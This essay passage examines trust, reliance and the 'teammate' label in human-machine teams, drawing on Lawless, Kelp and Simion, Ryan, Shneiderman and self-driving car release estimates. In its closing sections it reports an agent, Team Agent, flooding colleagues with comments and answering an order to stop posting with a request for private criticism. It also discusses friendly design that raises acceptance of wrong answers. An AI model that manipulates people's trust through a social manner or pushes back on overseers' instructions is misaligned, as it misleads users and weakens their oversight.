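Counting staff is also a poor way to measure waste when safety is at stake. By that measure, Uber became more efficient when it removed the second operator from each test car, but it also lost a safeguard. Lawless could reply that an operator with a real job isn't redundant, but then an analyst would have to know what each job is worth before counting anyone, so the count would no longer be an independent measure of waste.

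Researchers could test the theory more directly by giving several human-machine teams the same task, recording how much time each spends on coordination and on correcting misunderstandings, and comparing that with what it achieves. Team Agent clearly wasted some time when it mistook successive versions of documents for contradictions and left so many comments that, according to one participant, it "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". But a team that spends almost no time on coordination may be communicating badly, as Uber's car and operator were.

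The social claim doesn't depend on this theory, because people can refuse a machine, leave a limit undecided or relax as a machine improves whether or not the formula is true. A team could also waste no energy and still frighten everyone outside it.

The theory may even conflict with the social claim. Lawless lists government laws and business rules among the impediments a team should minimise, and the public's demands often take the form of laws and rules. He also objects to decisions by consensus because they let a minority block the majority. But he thinks free debate and a free press make countries more successful, which would be a reason to welcome public arguments about machines.

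### Build a trustworthy machine and let trust follow

An engineer could object that the job is to make a machine that deserves trust, and that people will then trust it. Trying to win their trust first can indeed go wrong. *Before and beyond trust*, a discussion of medical AI, warns that asking people to trust when they doubt they have good reason to can be counterproductive, because people tend to avoid depending on anyone who seems untrustworthy.

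Trustworthiness should come first, but trust doesn't always follow. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) imagine a joker who plants misleading evidence about a perfectly trustworthy person, which gives others good reason not to trust that person. Similarly, a false rumour lowered pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, says that reliable systems come from sound technical practices, such as keeping records that investigators can use after a failure. But he thinks safety also depends on how managers respond to reports of problems, and trust depends on independent oversight by regulators, auditors, insurers and others. An engineer who follows his advice has to address these social concerns before the machine is finished.

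An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises AI risk management for focusing on models and other technical components when harm often comes from how these interact with people and organisations. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the government built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had failed, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a developer can train a chatbot not to give certain answers, but the training can become less effective in long conversations that the developer didn't anticipate.

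The essay recommends starting with a particular harm, mapping its technical and organisational causes, and bringing in outside experts to decide where to intervene. Supporters of the model-centred approach reply that changing the model can prevent many later misuses at once. That is a good argument for a general-purpose model that millions of people use, but a weaker one for a team like Uber's. Better software would have helped there, but changing the driving software could not have fixed the lack of supervision.

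### Trust or reliance?

Some philosophers think that trust is the wrong concept for machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists what trust between people involves. Someone who trusts a friend to keep a secret:

- is confident that the friend will keep it;
- believes that the friend is able to;
- is vulnerable to what the friend does;
- may feel betrayed if the friend tells someone;
- thinks that the friend is acting out of goodwill or a sense of obligation.

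AI can meet the first three conditions, but Ryan argues that it can't meet the other two because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. He concludes that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. He worries that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes machines seem human and takes responsibility away from the people who develop and use them.

Kelp and Simion disagree. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that anything with a function has obligations of a sort. A heart ought to pump blood, and a working satellite navigation system ought to give accurate directions. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley about a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can predict he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them to you, so you have no right to feel betrayed if he stops. But people are entitled,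 on Kelp and Simion's view, to expect an AI to do what it is for.

Critics object that, on Kelp and Simion's account, a video recommendation system designed to keep people watching would seem trustworthy if it did so perfectly, even while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. This answer is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" much less reassuring, because a user has to ask who chose the system's function and why. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) rejects the idea that a tool has obligations at all. For example, a climber can rely on a rope even though the rope has made no commitment to hold.

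The philosopher Fei Song offers a compromise that suits human-machine teams rather well. She says we can trust a whole network of people and machines if the people are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some people unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works. They are right that this can happen.

Lawless's claim mostly holds if "reliance" replaces "trust". Users can still refuse to rely on a machine, and testers still have to find out when users refuse. Kelp and Simion point out that people may be unwilling to rely on an AI they don't trust, so changing the word wouldn't remove the problem. But Ryan's warning about responsibility is a good one. If a drone kills the wrong person, saying that it betrayed the pilot's trust draws attention away from whoever built and approved it.

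### The same words in two professions

Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, argue that engineers and social scientists use the same words in different senses. An engineer may use "trust" to mean something that can be built into a machine, usually reliability, while a social scientist means a relationship between people. Greenberg and Marble favour "experiential robotics", in which machines learn from people's experiences with them as well as from their own.

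Engineers tend to replace vulnerability with risk or uncertainty. A failure rate measures how often a machine goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the person has something to lose and the machine doesn't. Greenberg and Marble found this confusion even in a research review they otherwise praise. The review defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one has control, then reported an experiment in which people trusted a robot more if they had controlled it.

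"Ethics" also has two senses: how people should design and use machines, and what a machine must recognise to avoid doing harm. At a tournament in Moscow, a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger. A company with an excellent policy on privacy and bias could still build a robot that can't tell a finger from a chess piece.

These differences can affect a real project. Suppose a contract says that operators must trust a drone. The engineers show that it works 99.9% of the time and consider the requirement met, while the psychologists find that few operators would depend on it in combat. Both could be right, because they tested different things. Greenberg and Marble suggest measuring reliance instead of trust, by comparing how reliable people think a machine is with how reliable it has proved. Reliance is much easier to test, but it leaves out disagreements about goals, such as which troops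 a drone should protect.

### Teammate or tool?

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also thinks "teammate" is the wrong word. He argues that it encourages designers to build machines that imitate people when they should be using what computers do best, and that designers need to make human responsibility clear. He rejects the assumption that more automation means less human control. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets a surgeon make more precise cuts.

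Shneiderman's position is closer to Lawless's than it first appears. He warns against too much human control as well as too much automation, and he approves of some devices that overrule people without being their teammates, such as those that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars or prevent trains from taking bends too fast.

According to McCarthy, critics say that Shneiderman confuses a teammate of humans with a human teammate, although a dog can be a teammate without being human. They also think his usual examples, such as cameras and satellite navigation, are too simple to represent complex work. McCarthy mostly favours the word "teammate", and expects users to see such machines as teammates whatever designers call them.

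Calling a machine a "teammate" can affect how people work. Greenberg and Marble describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which some people worked with an autonomous system as a teammate and others directed it as a tool. The first group sent significantly more messages about the task. More messages aren't necessarily better, but a designer who uses the word casually may be changing how the team behaves.

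Users don't always accept the designer's label, though. The developers of Team Agent presented it as a virtual teammate, but one participant insisted, "My teammates are humans". Another team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". Another participant called it a "failing apprentice".

A paper that ten researchers presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026 helps to clarify this, although it is conceptual and reports no new experiments. RC Trust, a German research centre where two of the ten work, explains in *Tool or Team-Mate?* that the paper separates what an AI system does, how people experience it and what role it should have, including who is accountable for its decisions. A pilot's best move may depend on what a drone does even if the pilot thinks of it as equipment, and its commander is still responsible for the attack. Shneiderman's worry about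 responsibility is therefore compatible with Lawless's point about interdependence.

The label "team" also causes trouble in research. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings about one type apply to another. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) notes that a "team" may be one person taking advice from an AI, a classroom or a whole clinical workflow. A result from a classroom is weak evidence about a fighter pilot working with a drone, even if both are called human-AI teams.

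### Fear can cost lives

The most serious objection to designing around the public's fears is that people who could have lived will die if those fears delay a machine that is safer than humans. For this reason, Kalra and Groves favoured an early release of self-driving cars in their 2017 estimate.

A simplified example illustrates the argument. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars could do half the driving. The cars are 20% safer than human drivers now and will be 80% safer in five years, whatever the government does. If the government allows them now, they will save 100 lives a year at first (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 500 over five years. After that, they will save 400 a year whether the government allowed them immediately or waited the five years. Waiting therefore leads to 500 more deaths and has no benefit. If the cars also improve faster when they drive more,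 waiting leads to even more deaths.

But suppose that crashes in those early years frighten people, so that the cars do only 35% of the driving. After the fifth year, they will then save 280 lives a year, 120 fewer than if the government had waited. The early release will lose its 500-life advantage after a little over four more years (500/120 ≈ 4.2). If the fear fades sooner, releasing the cars early is still better.

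The case for releasing the cars early therefore depends on a prediction about the public. Someone who ignores people's fears can't make that prediction, so this objection partly supports the acceptance reading.

A government can also consider a fear without giving in to it. It could allow the cars in a few cities and publicly report every crash, which would produce evidence without exposing the whole country. Topcu and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks, while weak ones put people at risk now.

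Part of the objection still stands. If developers have to make a car 20 times as safe as a human driver because people misunderstand the risk, human drivers will keep killing people in the meantime. Lawless says engineers should consider social concerns, but the 2024 paper doesn't explain how to tell which concerns should change a design and which call for better information.

### When designing for trust becomes persuasion

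If distrust can lead to deaths, a developer may be tempted to increase trust without improving the machine. Greenberg and Marble warn that smiles, nods and eye contact can make people like a robot but don't make it more capable. They are particularly critical of apologies, because a machine usually can't identify what it is apologizing for and can't necessarily avoid repeating the mistake.

Team Agent's developers instructed it to be friendly. One participant trusted it more because of its social manner, while another dismissed the relationship as "entirely a veneer". When an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking in a team channel, it sent the lead a message asking them to make such criticism privately. A colleague who saw the message was impressed and concluded, "It has a feeling", although the message contained no evidence that the agent would be more useful next time.

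Designers can check whether a feature informs people or merely persuades them by counting how many right and wrong answers people accept. Suppose that a machine gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Friendlier voice | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Shows how sure it is | 72 | 4 | 76 |

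The friendlier voice nearly doubles the number of the machine's mistakes that people accept, while displaying the machine's confidence leads to just as many correct decisions and fewer mistakes. A company that measured only how often people accepted the machine's answers would still choose the voice. The display would be no better than the voice if the machine often displayed high confidence in wrong answers, so designers would have to test for that too.

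Developers can also let a machine earn trust gradually. Participants in the Team Agent study thought the agent should gain freedom to act as it proved itself, and Qadri and colleagues recommend releasing its more independent abilities in stages, with the users' consent. For example, the agent might suggest meetings for a month before it could schedule any. This works only if users can refuse the next stage. They also have more reason to believe the results if someone other than the developer checks them.
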